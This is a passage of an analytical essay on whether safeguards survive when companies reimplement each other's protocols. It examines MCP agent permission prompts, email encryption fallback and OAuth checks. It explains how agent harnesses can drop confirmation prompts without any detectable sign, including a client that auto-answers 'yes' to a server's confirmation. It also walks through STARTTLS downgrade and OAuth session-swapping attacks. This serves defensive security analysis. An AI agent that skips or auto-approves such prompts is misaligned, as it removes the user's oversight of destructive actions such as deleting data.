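# What happens to safety features when competitors reimplement each other's agent protocols

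## How agent protocols get copied, and where their safeguards sit

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as reading files, running commands or querying a database. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as everything in an agent except the model. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. A harness needs an agreed message format to reach outside tools, and companies often adopt a competitor's format rather than design their own. To do this, they write a reimplementation, which is a new program that accepts or produces the other product's messages or files. Once many products do this, the format becomes a de facto protocol, whether or not a standards body has approved it.

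The main example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 to connect AI applications to outside tools and data. Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven coding agents in July 2026 and found MCP in eight of them. That same month, the protocol's maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main SDKs (ready-made code libraries for developers) in their release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Companies also copy smaller things. Codex, for example, has adopted Claude Code's names for hooks, which are the user's own scripts that a harness runs at fixed moments.

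Some parts of the protocols that companies copy exist to prevent harm, such as a login requirement or a prompt asking the user to confirm a deletion. Whether companies copy these safeguards along with the format may depend a good deal on where the safeguards sit in the system.

### One tool call, there and back

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to delete old test records from a company database. The agent contains an MCP client, which requests tools from an MCP server, a program that may run on the same machine or across the internet. The client has already requested a list of tools, and the server has returned each tool's name, description and input format. The harness shows this list to the model. One of the tools, `execute_sql`, runs database queries.

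The model picks `execute_sql` and writes the query, but so far this is only text and hasn't affected the database. The harness determines what happens to that text, and it can apply the first safeguard here, a permission prompt that asks the user to allow or refuse the action. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) assigns consent and security policy to the "host", the application that contains the clients, which in a coding agent is the harness.

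If the user agrees, or if the harness never asks, the client sends something like this:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "execute_sql",
    "arguments": {
      "query": "DELETE FROM records WHERE is_test = true"
    }
  }
}
```

The full message also includes an ID number, the protocol version and a statement of what the client supports. It has no standard field to record whether a person approved the call.

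If a remote server requires a login, the client attaches an access token. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the server rejects any call with a missing or invalid token and returns HTTP status 401 ("unauthorized"). A server on the user's own machine gets its credentials from the local environment. Servers must also check the input and the caller's permissions.

A sandbox works underneath all this, enforcing limits from outside the model on the files, networks and processes that a program can reach. If the sandbox around a local server blocks the network route to the production database, the deletion fails even if the user clicked "allow" without reading.

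Since July 2026 the server can also pause a call and return a question for the user, such as "Delete 3 files?", the example in the maintainers' announcement of the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The client collects an answer and resends the original call with the answer attached. Then the query runs, the result goes back to the client, and the harness passes it to the model, which continues its work. A log can record each step. The July revision standardized the field names for tracing, so one record can cover a call's whole path from the application through the client and server to whatever the server contacts next.

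### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

Internet specifications use a few capitalised words to show how binding each rule is, and MCP uses the same words. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines them. (RFCs are the numbered documents in which internet engineers publish standards and advice.) MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks a recommendation that implementers may ignore for valid reasons, but only after understanding and weighing the consequences. MAY marks an optional feature, and products that include it must still work with products that leave it out.

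Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) places most of its mandatory requirements on servers, which MUST validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and clean up their outputs. Clients SHOULD ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the inputs before sending them, and keep a log. There SHOULD also be a human who can refuse a tool call, but the protocol prescribes no particular user interface. The wording on human refusal is the same as in the November 2025 edition, although the July 2026 revision removed the opening handshake and sessions, among many other changes (Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, 2026).

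SHOULD is a defensible choice for this rule, though it lets anyone who copies the protocol legitimately leave the rule out. There is a case for MUST, which Bradner reserved for what two programs need in order to interoperate, or for limiting behaviour that could cause harm. Deleting someone's records seems to fall under the second. But he also warned against using MUST to force a method on implementers, and an agent that works overnight in an isolated test machine has nobody to ask.

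Leiba (2017), in *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words*, settled that key words such as "must" carry their special meaning only in capitals, and that a lower-case "must" is ordinary English. The overview in Model Context Protocol (2025) uses the lower-case form: "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before exposing user data to servers". Leiba added that a sentence can bind implementers without any of the key words, so this line could still be binding, but two careful engineers could read it differently. The specification also states that the protocol cannot itself enforce consent, privacy or tool safety, as TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* reported.

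Bradner wrote that most implementers were not part of the discussions behind a specification, so its authors should explain what goes wrong when someone skips a rule. The problem is worse for an engineer who works from a competitor's product and has no specification at all.

### Fail open, fail closed

Suppose a harness runs a user's script before every tool call to catch dangerous calls, and the script crashes. The check fails open if the call goes ahead anyway, and fails closed if the harness stops the call.

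A settings file written for one harness may contain a restriction that a second harness has no code for. The second harness can skip the line, which silently removes the restriction, or refuse to run. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for a filter between clients and servers, requires the stricter response. Every component "MUST deny on error, never silently permit".

Strictness also means that an outdated script can halt harmless work. The history of SSH, the standard tool for logging in to remote computers, suggests how much users mind this kind of inconvenience. When an SSH program first connects to an unfamiliar server, it has nothing to check the server's key against, so it accepts the key on trust, which is similar to failing open. In *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, Thaler and Aboba (2008) report that experts criticised this but users liked it. It spared everyone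 from setting up a central key service, and SSH beat its more demanding rivals.

### What the other side can detect

A server that requires an access token rejects calls without one, so a developer who leaves it out of a new client sees the error within minutes and fixes it. Leaving out the permission prompt causes no such error, because the messages stay exactly the same and the server returns the result as before. The product arguably looks faster without the prompt.

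| Safeguard | Who applies it | MCP wording, July 2026 | What the other program notices if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login token | Client sends it, server checks it | Optional overall; where a server uses it, an invalid token MUST get a 401 | The call fails |
| Permission prompt | Harness | SHOULD | Nothing |
| Log of tool calls | Client | SHOULD | Nothing |
| Input validation | Server | MUST | Nothing, while the client's inputs are valid |
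| Sandbox | Operating system or container | No rule among those for tools | Nothing |

Even if a specification says that servers MUST validate inputs, a server that validates nothing still works with every honest client, so normal use does not reveal the missing safeguard.

The hypothesis to test is that copiers are more likely to lose safeguards that other programs can't detect. The best argument for it comes from Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, a paper for the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the technical direction of internet standards. They argue that the real test of a new implementation is whether it works with the programs already in use, and that this informal test can override the written specification. Such a test covers only what passes between the programs, so it would not reveal that a permission prompt is missing.

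Thomson and Schinazi mainly criticize an old maxim of internet engineering, to be strict in what you send and tolerant in what you accept. Tolerance lets faulty programs come into use. Newer programs then have to accommodate the faults, and in time a fault can become part of the de facto standard. For example, some servers for TLS, the encryption layer of the web, used to drop the connection when a client's opening message ended in an empty extension field, so developers of client software had to learn of the bug and arrange their messages around it. Thomson and Schinazi see two stable outcomes. If most existing programs refuse faulty input, newcomers have to comply with the standard, but if most accept it, newcomers have strong reason to do the same.

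So detectability helps a safeguard only if somebody refuses connections that lack it. HTTP/2, a revision of the web's main protocol, is the encouraging case. It includes an error code for inadequate security, and Thomson and Schinazi credit the code and its associated rules with improving the security of software already in use. The specification for BGP, the protocol by which networks exchange routes, required a router to reset the session when it received a malformed update. The neighbouring router would easily notice a reset, yet few implementers followed the rule. Many routers treated the affected route as withdrawn instead, and a later standard codified gentler rules. Presumably implementers thought one bad route did not justify losing a whole session. They dropped a rule that was detectable, mandatory and fail-closed, which counts against any simple version of the hypothesis.

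The paper's remedy, refusing to deal with programs that break the rules, is also of limited use here. A harness that never asks the user anything still sends messages that follow the rules, so a server has no grounds to refuse them. Even in the paper's own field, approval within the IAB was "broad but not unanimous", because some engineers doubted that the advice fits every situation.

Designers can move a safeguard into the messages that a protocol requires. When a server returns "Delete 3 files?", it doesn't delete them unless the client answers. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this mechanism to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data, according to its head of product in the July release post. But the server can't verify that a person answered, because a client that always replies "yes" on the user's behalf sends the same message as one that asked.

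### Why a copier would drop a safeguard, or keep it

The most obvious reason to drop a safeguard is to avoid the work it requires. Thaler and Aboba advise designers who have found a promising niche to see whether they can remove complexity, and a safeguard that no other program checks is easy to remove. They also observe that protocols spread best when the people who do the work get the benefit. Permission prompts fit that pattern badly, because the developer builds them and the user puts up with the interruption, while much of the benefit goes to whoever owns the data.

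Leaving safeguards out also doesn't necessarily hurt an agent's measured performance. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research harness of about 100 lines, has no safety controls beyond limits on cost and the number of steps. Barbaste and colleagues note that its reported scores on a standard test of software repair are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger, though the figures come from different models and dates. Formal compatibility tests may not catch missing safeguards either. Since July 2026, a new standard feature of MCP has needed a matching scenario in the official conformance tests, which check whether an implementation does what the specification requires. A test that exchanges messages can confirm that a server returns a 401 error when a request lacks valid credentials, but not that an application shows the user a dialog box.

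Early adopters put little pressure on developers to include safeguards. Thaler and Aboba compared eight cases and concluded that a protocol's initial success depends on whether it meets a real need and whether people can adopt it without everyone changing at once. Security did not seem to matter at that stage. The early web, for example, succeeded even though it sent passwords in readable form. Thaler and Aboba reason that attackers often ignore a protocol's flaws until enough people use it to make an attack worthwhile. The outcome then depends on whether engineers can still change the design. Wi-Fi's first encryption scheme, WEP, was badly flawed, but the Wi-Fi standard was flexible enough for engineers to replace WEP. Some early multiplayer games could not prevent cheating and failed.

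This evidence is suggestive at most. Thaler and Aboba picked their cases to illustrate their conclusions, as they more or less acknowledge, and they studied whether protocols spread, not whether safeguards survive in copies. WEP is even a counterexample, because people adopted it for its security when there was no alternative.

Business customers are the most obvious reason to keep or strengthen a safeguard. A company that buys coding agents for thousands of staff can read the documentation, test the product and demand a prompt or a sandbox, so its security team can often detect what an MCP server cannot. Barbaste and colleagues found that harness makers had added controls for company administrators by mid-2026. In their comparison, Codex has the most elaborate safety features, with policy rules, a second model that reviews approvals, and sandboxes for three operating systems. Codex also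 copied Claude Code's hook names, which shows that a product can copy a format without cutting back on safety.

Governments add some pressure. In May 2026 the US National Security Agency published *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, guidance on gaps that organisations need to close before using MCP where security is critical. The weaknesses it lists include poor approval workflows, inconsistent behaviour between implementations and limited logging. The law firm Reed Smith has since published an explainer on the guidance, which is weak evidence about liability but does bring the warning to company lawyers' attention. Concern for reputation probably adds pressure too, since a company whose agent wipes a customer's database takes the blame, whoever designed the message format.

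### Four questions for every case

To count a case for or against the hypothesis, one must know what the safeguard was, especially whether another program could detect its absence, and how strongly the original required it. A copy that omits a safeguard marked MAY still complies with the specification. Where no specification existed, the "requirement" may be only one product's default setting.

The third question is whether the copies kept the safeguard, dropped it, weakened it, made it stricter, or kept its name but changed its meaning. A changed meaning is easy to miss because the settings file looks the same. The last question is what, if anything, later changed the copies' behaviour: an attack, a large customer, a revised specification, or a dominant company that began to refuse non-compliant messages. If undetectable safeguards return without any program ever refusing a message, customers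 and regulators matter more than the hypothesis allows.

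## Email: optional encryption and sender checks in SMTP

Engineers have been writing competing programs for email since 1982, when Jonathan Postel published the specification of SMTP (Simple Mail Transfer Protocol) as RFC 821. The original design had almost no safeguards that a new program could leave out. Other people added safeguards later, but existing users were free to ignore them.

When Alice at source.example writes to Bob at destination.example, her mail program passes the message to her organisation's mail server. That server looks up destination.example in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's public directory, and finds an MX record, which names the machine that accepts Bob's mail. Alice's server connects to that machine and gives it a return address, the recipient's address and the text. Bob later collects the message using another protocol.

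Under the 1982 design, Bob's server had no way to check the return address, so a stranger could use Alice's. A server would also forward a message to a third organisation without checking whether the sender had any right to use the server. Both omissions made sense at the time, because the network connected mainly universities, research centres and military sites, and forwarding helped mail reach machines that had no direct connection.

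### Open relays

A server that forwards mail from anyone to anyone is an open relay. Spammers found that they could send a stranger's server one message and a long list of recipients for it to deliver to. Hoffman (2002), in *Allowing Relaying in SMTP*, a report for the Internet Mail Consortium, noted that many companies had lost time and money dealing with responses to spam sent through their servers.

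In 1997 the security-testing firm NTA Monitor found that 91% of the UK corporate mail servers it tested were open to this abuse. In a later round the figure was 1%, according to LinuxSecurity's *open relay spam is dying out*.

Blocklists probably explain part of the fall. From 1997, the MAPS RBL published the addresses of machines that sent or relayed spam. Any mail server could check the list during a connection and refuse mail from a listed machine. Anyone can detect an open relay by trying to send a message through it, so operators who left one open now risked having their mail refused.

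Software defaults also changed. By about 2000, the main mail programs shipped with relaying closed, according to *Open Mail Relay Abuse*, an anonymous history whose dates are a little unreliable. Official advice on what mail software should do about spam did not come until seventeen years after RFC 821, in *Anti-Spam Recommendations for SMTP MTAs* (Lindberg, 1999). The NTA Monitor figures can't separate the effect of the blocklists from that of the defaults.

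Some operators objected to closing relays. In a November 1999 exchange on the network operators' mailing list NANOG (1999), one complained that his company's secure email service could work only if it relayed mail for outsiders, and that the people closing relays ignored legitimate uses. Another replied that servers could now require a login, so there was no excuse for leaving a relay open to everyone.

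### STARTTLS and its fallback

Closing the relays did not make email more private, because servers still sent messages as readable text through routers that neither side controlled. Hoffman (2002), who also wrote the relay surveys, set out the standard remedy in *SMTP Service Extension for Secure SMTP over Transport Layer Security*. Its STARTTLS command lets two mail servers switch an ordinary connection to TLS encryption.

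The sending server connects and introduces itself, and the receiving server replies with a list of the features it supports:

```
250-mail.destination.example
250-8BITMIME
250-STARTTLS
250 DSN
```

In the third line, the receiver offers encryption. The sender responds with the command `STARTTLS`, the receiver accepts, and the two negotiate keys. Both then discard what they learned before the negotiation, because an attacker could have altered it. The sender introduces itself again over the encrypted connection and delivers the message.

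The offer of encryption itself travels unencrypted. If the third line is missing, the sender normally delivers the message as plain text. The sender gets the same reply whether the receiver has no encryption or somebody along the route deleted the line. Hoffman described this attack in the standard. If the offer arrives but encryption then fails, he let the sender continue unencrypted, try again later, or return the message to its author.

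He said mail software must include a setting to require encryption with selected partners. But a public server, meaning one listed in a domain's MX record, MUST NOT require STARTTLS before it accepts mail for its own users. He wrote this rule to protect interoperability, because in 2002 a server that required encryption would have lost mail from every sender whose software lacked the extension. The standard prohibited the kind of refusal that Thomson and Schinazi later recommended to keep implementations compliant.

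### What the 2015 measurements found

Thirteen years later, Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) measured the result in *Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM*. They used logs of Gmail's connections with other mail servers from January 2014 to April 2015, and scanned the mail servers of the million most popular web domains.

In Gmail's logs, encrypted connections rose from 33% to 60% of incoming connections and from 52% to 80% of outgoing ones in sixteen months. Much of this growth came from a few companies. In May 2014, the outgoing share jumped from 47% to 71% in under three weeks, probably because Yahoo and Outlook had turned encryption on.

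In the scan, 792,494 domains had working mail servers, and 82% of those offered STARTTLS. Only about 35% had a trusted certificate (signed proof of a server's identity) that matched the name of the server or the domain. Durumeric and colleagues argue that operators had little incentive to buy and maintain good certificates because senders almost never checked them.

They also examined the five most popular mail server programs, which are separate implementations of the same protocol. Exim, Sendmail and Microsoft Exchange tried to encrypt outgoing mail by default. Postfix and qmail sent it unencrypted unless an administrator changed the settings. All five fell back to plain text when encryption was unavailable.

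To find out whether anyone exploited the fallback, the researchers sent the STARTTLS command to servers across the internet. Many servers repeat an unrecognised command in their error message, so the researchers could see what had arrived. In thousands of cases it was `XXXXXXXX`. Including servers whose offer of encryption had been garbled, the researchers counted 41,405 machines behind equipment that blocked encryption. In one week of April 2015, such blocking affected 96% of the mail Gmail received from Tunisia and more than 20% of the mail from six other countries.

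The paper's abstract attributes this to "network attackers", but its evidence is more mixed. Cisco advertised the replacement with Xs as a firewall feature that let companies inspect their mail. An administrator could have switched it on without realising that it exposed messages to everyone else on the route.

### The fallback in 2026

The share of domains that accept encrypted mail may not have changed much since. Park, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *They Will See Johnny's Message*, completed a TLS connection with 540,650 of 666,181 mail domains, or 81%. The two scans counted mail domains differently, so the comparison is only approximate.

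Senders look better. *Unraveling the Complexities of MTA-STS Deployment and Management in Securing Email* (Ashiq, Fiebig and Chung, 2025) uses tests in which volunteers had sent mail to a measurement platform from 2,394 domains. About 95% of the domains encrypted it, but volunteers who test their own mail security are probably more careful than average.

Postfix did not make encryption the default for outgoing mail until version 3.11, released by March 2026. According to its release notes, the change applies only to installations with an up-to-date compatibility setting. With the new default, Postfix still delivers mail unencrypted when encryption is unavailable. An announcement by Postfix (2025) includes a log entry from such a delivery, in which `tls=may:none` records the lack of encryption and `status=sent` shows that Postfix sent the message anyway.

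Park and colleagues also tested how large providers behave when encryption fails. They set up a receiving server that accepted only new key-exchange methods designed to resist quantum computers, but that still accepted unencrypted mail. Six of the eight providers could not use those methods. Of these six, Google and Proton held the message throughout the day-long test. Mailgun tried encryption twice more and then sent the message in plain text, while Yahoo, Outlook and Zoho sent it in plain text within a second. So a receiver that tightens its encryption requirements without also refusing plain text can end up receiving unencrypted mail.

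### MTA-STS and DANE

Two later standards let a receiving domain announce in advance that its servers support encryption, so a sender will notice if the offer is missing.

With MTA-STS, Bob's organisation publishes a DNS record and puts a policy file on a secure website. The file lists the organisation's mail servers, a mode and an expiry time. In "enforce" mode, a participating sender may deliver only over TLS to a listed server with a valid certificate. In "testing" mode, it may deliver even if those checks fail. The sender keeps a copy of the policy until it expires, so an attacker would have to interfere with the first lookup to bypass the policy. Engineers at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Comcast were among those who proposed the scheme (Lidzborski and Pevarnek, 2016, *More Encryption, More Notifications, More Email Security*).

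With DANE, a domain publishes a DNS record that identifies its mail server's key. DNSSEC, a system of digital signatures on DNS entries, reveals any tampering. DANE avoids the risky first lookup but requires DNSSEC, which only around 5% of domains use, according to APNIC's *SMTP downgrade attacks and MTA-STS* (2024).

MTA-STS is even rarer. *MTA-STS adoption*, a scan by URIports, a company that hosts MTA-STS policies, found that 0.7% of the top million domains used it in January 2026, up from 0.3% two years earlier. About 54% of the domains using it in January 2026 had their policy set to "enforce".

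MTA-STS is easy to misconfigure, and a domain's owner may never find out. Ashiq and colleagues found 68,030 domains with MTA-STS records in September 2024. Of these, 20,144 had faults, but only 640 of the faulty domains risked losing mail. A sender that can't fetch or read a policy generally sends the mail as if there were none, so MTA-STS partly fails open, like the design it was meant to fix.

The volunteers' tests provide a rough check on the hypothesis that copiers tend to lose safeguards whose absence is hard to detect. A receiver can see at once whether a sender encrypts, but it can't tell whether the sender would have held the message back if encryption had failed, unless it tests the sender with deliberately varied policies, as the platform did. About 95% of the sending domains encrypted with STARTTLS, but only 20% checked MTA-STS and 30% checked DANE. This fits the hypothesis, though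 the gap could also exist because STARTTLS is much older and simpler.

### Who really sent the message

Encryption between servers does not reveal whether the return address is genuine. Three further additions, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, deal with that. Take a shop that emails a receipt to Bob from a server at the address 192.0.2.10. Its domain, shop.example, has these DNS entries:

```
shop.example                 v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.10 -all
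s1._domainkey.shop.example   k=rsa; p=MIIBIjANBgkq...
_dmarc.shop.example          v=DMARC1; p=reject
```

The SPF entry lists the machines allowed to send for the domain, and Bob's server finds the connecting address on that list. For DKIM, the shop's server has added a digital signature to the message, and Bob's server verifies it with the public key in the second entry. DMARC then requires that at least one of these two checks passed for the domain in the "From" line that Bob sees. At least one did, so the receipt arrives.

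A fraudster sends Bob a fake invoice with billing@shop.example in the "From" line. The hidden return address uses the fraudster's own domain, which has a valid SPF entry, so SPF passes. DMARC still fails, because that domain doesn't match shop.example and the message has no signature from the shop. In the third entry, the shop asks Bob's server to reject such messages. If that entry contained `p=none`, the shop would be asking for no action.

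In 2015 Durumeric and colleagues found SPF on 47% of the top million domains that had mail servers, and DMARC on 1.1%. Strict policies caused trouble because mailing lists often alter the messages they pass on, which breaks the DKIM signature. When Yahoo asked other servers in 2014 to reject all messages that failed the checks, it received many complaints.

SPF still spread widely. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) reports it on 79.3% of popular domains with mail servers, apparently from data that predate the large providers' 2024 rules. Mandates also raised adoption where an authority could impose them. In 2017 the US government told its civilian agencies to adopt DMARC and move to a policy of rejecting mail that fails its checks. The share of agencies using DMARC rose from about 14% to over 91% in eighteen months, according to *The Coverage Gap* (2026).

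### The mailbox providers begin to refuse

The largest mailbox providers could come close to giving such an order to the world's mail servers, though no government could. Google had already required some form of authentication for mail to Gmail, which cut unauthenticated messages by 75%, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). In October 2023, *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) announced stricter rules for bulk senders, those sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. The rules took effect in February 2024. Yahoo and AOL introduced theirs at the same time, according to *Changes at Gmail and Yahoo starting from February 1st, 2024*, the City of Montreal's notice to its own senders. Microsoft followed in 2025 with similar rules for its consumer Outlook addresses.

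Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* requires bulk mail to have both SPF and DKIM, a "From" line that matches one of them, and a TLS connection. Gmail can slow down, reject or file as spam any message that doesn't meet these requirements. The error code is 5.7.27 for missing SPF, 5.7.29 for missing TLS and 5.7.30 for missing DKIM. Google gradually began rejecting messages in April 2024 and tightened enforcement in November 2025.

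Google's *Email sender guidelines* date the TLS rule to December 2023. The rule looks like a plain breach of the 2002 standard, because Gmail's public servers now require encryption from some senders, which Hoffman said a public server MUST NOT do. The specification had kept encryption optional, but it became mandatory for bulk mail because one very large receiver decided to refuse messages without it.

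According to tech360.tv, Google says unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65% and that its users received 265 billion fewer of them in 2024. Google also counted 50% more bulk senders following good practice. It has not published its method for these figures, but the direction is plausible. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports that 2.5 million domains newly published authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of 2024, before the gradual rejections started. Some of those domains would have done so anyway, and Valimail, which sells DMARC services, gives no figure for an ordinary two months for comparison.

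The DMARC requirement is weaker than the adoption figures may make it look. Google accepts a record with `p=none`, so a company can comply without asking receivers to reject forged mail. The US agencies, however, eventually had to move to `p=reject`.

### Whether encryption had to be optional

The best defence of STARTTLS is that nobody could have deployed a mandatory version. In 2002, a server that refused plain text would have cut its users off from most of their correspondents, and its operator would soon have dropped the rule. The optional version let any two servers encrypt as soon as both were ready, which protected a great deal of mail that would otherwise have been readable. Encryption prevents passive eavesdropping even when the sender can't verify the certificate. APNIC cites this, along with reliable delivery, as the reason most senders accept certificates they don't trust. Stricter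 alternatives have been available for years, but MTA-STS still covers under 1% of popular domains.

This seems right about the early years. Durumeric and colleagues thought it still held in 2015, when they wrote that providers could not refuse unencrypted delivery until nearly everyone had adopted STARTTLS. It is less convincing as a defence of the next decade, because the standard set no date or threshold after which public servers could refuse unencrypted mail. Providers could also encourage encryption without refusing mail. Gmail began showing a red lock icon beside unencrypted messages in 2016, and encrypted incoming mail rose by 25% in 44 days, according to Lidzborski and Pevarnek, although it had already been growing quickly.

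Recent figures also suggest that receivers are better placed than senders to insist on encryption first, though both samples are rough. A sender that insisted might fail to reach nearly a fifth of mail domains, while a receiver that insisted would turn away perhaps one sending domain in twenty. Gmail was in an especially strong position, since a company that sends 5,000 messages a day to Gmail users can hardly give up reaching them.

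## OAuth: login security left to each developer

Companies that let people sign in to other apps with their accounts have power over developers, much as Gmail does over bulk senders. If Facebook or Google refuses to serve an app, the app loses that company's login button. But for years, these companies left several important checks to each app's developer.

OAuth is a protocol that lets a user give an app limited access to an account at another company without revealing the password. MCP's authorization rules build on OAuth, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*. Before OAuth, apps often asked for the password itself. According to *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard also known as RFC 6749, the app then had to store the password and could reach everything in the account. A user who wanted to shut out one app had to change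 the password, which shut out all the others.

OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a string that grants certain permissions for a limited time. A few large companies write the provider's side of the protocol, while a huge number of developers write the app's side. More than a million websites already accepted Facebook logins when Sun and Beznosov tested some of the most popular ones in *The Devil is in the (Implementation) Details* (2012).

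### One connection, message by message

Suppose Maya uses an app at scan.example that turns paper documents into PDFs and wants it to save them in her storage account at files.example. The app's developers have already registered it with files.example, which gave them an ID and a secret.

Maya clicks "Connect storage". The app sends her browser to files.example with an authorization request:

```
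https://files.example/authorize
  ?response_type=code
  &client_id=scanapp
  &redirect_uri=https://scan.example/callback
  &scope=save_files
  &state=k7Qz93
```

The `redirect_uri` is the return address, the page to which files.example should send Maya's browser afterwards. The `scope` is the permission that the app wants. Maya logs in on files.example's own page and agrees, and her browser goes back to the app with the authorization response:

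```
https://scan.example/callback?code=Sp81xA&state=k7Qz93
```

The app must exchange the code for an access token before it can open Maya's files. Without going through the browser, the app's server sends files.example a token request containing the code, the return address and the app's secret. If all three are correct, files.example replies with a token response containing the access token. The app attaches that token to every later resource request, such as "save this PDF". The code works only once, and Hardt recommends that it expire within ten minutes.

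This exchange is the authorization-code flow. Its main advantage is that the token never passes through the browser, where other people's scripts might read it.

### From signed requests to bearer tokens

In OAuth 1.0, an app also had to sign its requests. It computed a signature from the request and a secret key, and the provider checked that signature. A thief who copied a token but not the key could not use the token to make new requests. The Black Hat presentation *1000 Ways To Die In Mobile OAuth* shows the provider verifying a signature at three points in a single exchange.

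OAuth 2.0 dropped the signatures and relied on TLS to protect messages in transit. It usually uses bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. According to Sun and Beznosov, the new version appealed to developers because it was easier to implement, as many had struggled to construct the signatures.

Eran Hammer, the lead author and editor of OAuth 2.0, thought the new version gave up too much. In July 2012, after three years and more than two dozen drafts, he resigned, withdrew his name and left the working group, according to his post as reproduced by Financial Cryptography. *OAuth 2.0* (2012), a reposted news report, quotes him calling the new version "more complex, less interoperable, less useful, more incomplete, and most importantly, less secure". He objected in particular that it "got rid of all signatures and cryptography at the protocol level", according to an excerpt Carvalho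 (2012) forwarded in *OAuth 2.0 and the road to hell*.

In *Re: Oauth blog post* (2012), a mailing list discussion at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the standard, one participant wrote that Hammer had stepped down because the group did not agree with certain design decisions. Another message expressed the hope that web developers would "just use a library" and never need to read the specification.

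The signatures do not fit well with the hypothesis that copiers mainly lose safeguards whose absence is hard to detect. A provider could detect a missing signature at once and reject the request, but the signatures still disappeared because the people who wrote the next version removed them.

Hammer's case also has a weak point, because signatures protect users only while the key stays secret. Many developers put the key inside the mobile app, where anyone who took the app apart could read it. The Black Hat slides show one such key, used for Twitter logins, in Pinterest's code. The researchers notified Pinterest and Quora in 2014, and both revoked their keys. A provider that verified a signature still could not tell whether the app's developer had kept the key private.

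### What the state value protects

The value `state=k7Qz93` in Maya's request is a random string that the app generates and stores for her browser session. When files.example sends her browser back, the app compares the returned value with the stored one.

Suppose the developers leave out `state`. An attacker opens scan.example, starts to connect their own storage account, and stops just before the final redirect. The attacker now has an unused address, `https://scan.example/callback?code=Hq20vB`, and lures Maya to a web page that makes her browser open it. The app receives a valid code from Maya's browser, so it links the attacker's storage to Maya's account. From then on, her scanned bank statements go to the attacker's folder. If the app had used `state`, it would have found no matching value in Maya's session and stopped.

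Engineers call this cross-site request forgery, or CSRF. The standard requires apps to protect against it: "The client MUST implement CSRF protection for its redirection URI". The "client" is the app, and the "redirection URI" is its return address. But the standard only recommends a method. The client "SHOULD utilize the 'state' request parameter" to carry the protective value, and Hardt's list of fields marks `state` as RECOMMENDED.

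A reasonable explanation for the softer wording is that an app can protect itself in other ways, such as by putting the random value into the return address, so requiring `state` would have prohibited apps that were already safe. But a provider then has no clear grounds to refuse a request without `state`, because it can't tell whether the app has some other protection.

An ordinary login works even if the developer has ignored the MUST. The provider must return `state` if the app sent it, and otherwise returns only the code. The app exchanges the code for a token, Maya's PDFs arrive in her folder, and a developer who tests the feature has no reason to suspect a problem. If an app sends a fresh `state` value every time but never checks the one that comes back, its messages look the same as those of an app that does check it.

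### How often developers got it wrong

Sun and Beznosov provide unusually direct early evidence because they tried the attacks. They started from Google's list of the 1,000 most visited websites, removed 527 that were not in English, and kept the 96 that accepted Facebook logins. They could not see the sites' code, so they studied the messages passing through the browser. They first examined 15 sites by hand, then built tools to test five attacks on all 96.

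The attack on Maya, called session swapping, worked on 34% of the sites. The authorization-code flow is safer, but it does not add the missing check, and sites using it did no better than the others. The published percentages imply that roughly two in five of these sites failed, against a little over a quarter of the sites that received tokens through the browser.

On 64% of the sites, an attacker could log in as somebody else with a stolen or guessed credential. Another weakness, found on 9%, was that the site accepted Facebook profile details as proof of identity, so an attacker needed only the victim's public account identifier to log in. On 91%, an attacker who could run a script on one of the site's pages could steal a token. That figure overstates the immediate danger because the attacker first needed another flaw in the site or browser, though such flaws were common.

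Using a library did not necessarily make a login secure, because Facebook's own library was one source of the trouble. It stored access tokens in a browser cookie that others could intercept on an unencrypted connection. Facebook changed this in December 2011, in an update that also broke existing logins. When Sun and Beznosov repeated their tests, many sites had started saving the token in a cookie themselves or passing it in a web address. Tokens still travelled unprotected at 32% of the sites.

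The sample was small, English-language and limited to sites with Facebook logins. Outside testing can also miss flaws, so the true rates may have been higher.

Mobile apps added a further difficulty. Chen, Pei and colleagues (2014) point out in *OAuth Demystified for Mobile Application Developers* that OAuth was designed to grant websites access to data, but large providers had turned it into a login system and developers had moved it to phones. Developers kept the token's format but treated the token as proof of identity. A token that means "this app may read Maya's profile" does not prove that the person presenting it is Maya. If Maya once gave a token to a dishonest app, the app's owner might be able to use it to log in as her elsewhere.

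Chen and colleagues first searched the documentation for points that would confuse a mobile developer, then examined more than 600 popular apps. Of the 149 that used OAuth, 89 (59.7%) had implemented it incorrectly and were vulnerable. Most of the companies the researchers contacted confirmed the problems, and some fixed them. Two years later, three researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong found that 41.2% of the apps they tested were open to account hijacking, according to Slashdot's *1 Billion Mobile Apps Exposed To Account Hijacking Through OAuth 2.0 Flaw*. The three studies tested different flaws in different samples, so the figures do not show a trend.

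These figures are now old, and the later evidence on `state` doesn't include a count. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues), which the IETF published as RFC 9700 in January 2025, says that "many OAuth clients do not use or check state properly" and treats this as settled experience. The claim is credible because it comes from specialists who had spent years on OAuth's failures, but it can't show whether the 34% has fallen.

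### PKCE

RFC 9700's main answer to the problem is to have the provider do the checking. The method is PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), which engineers first designed for apps on phones and computers. It adds two values to Maya's connection:

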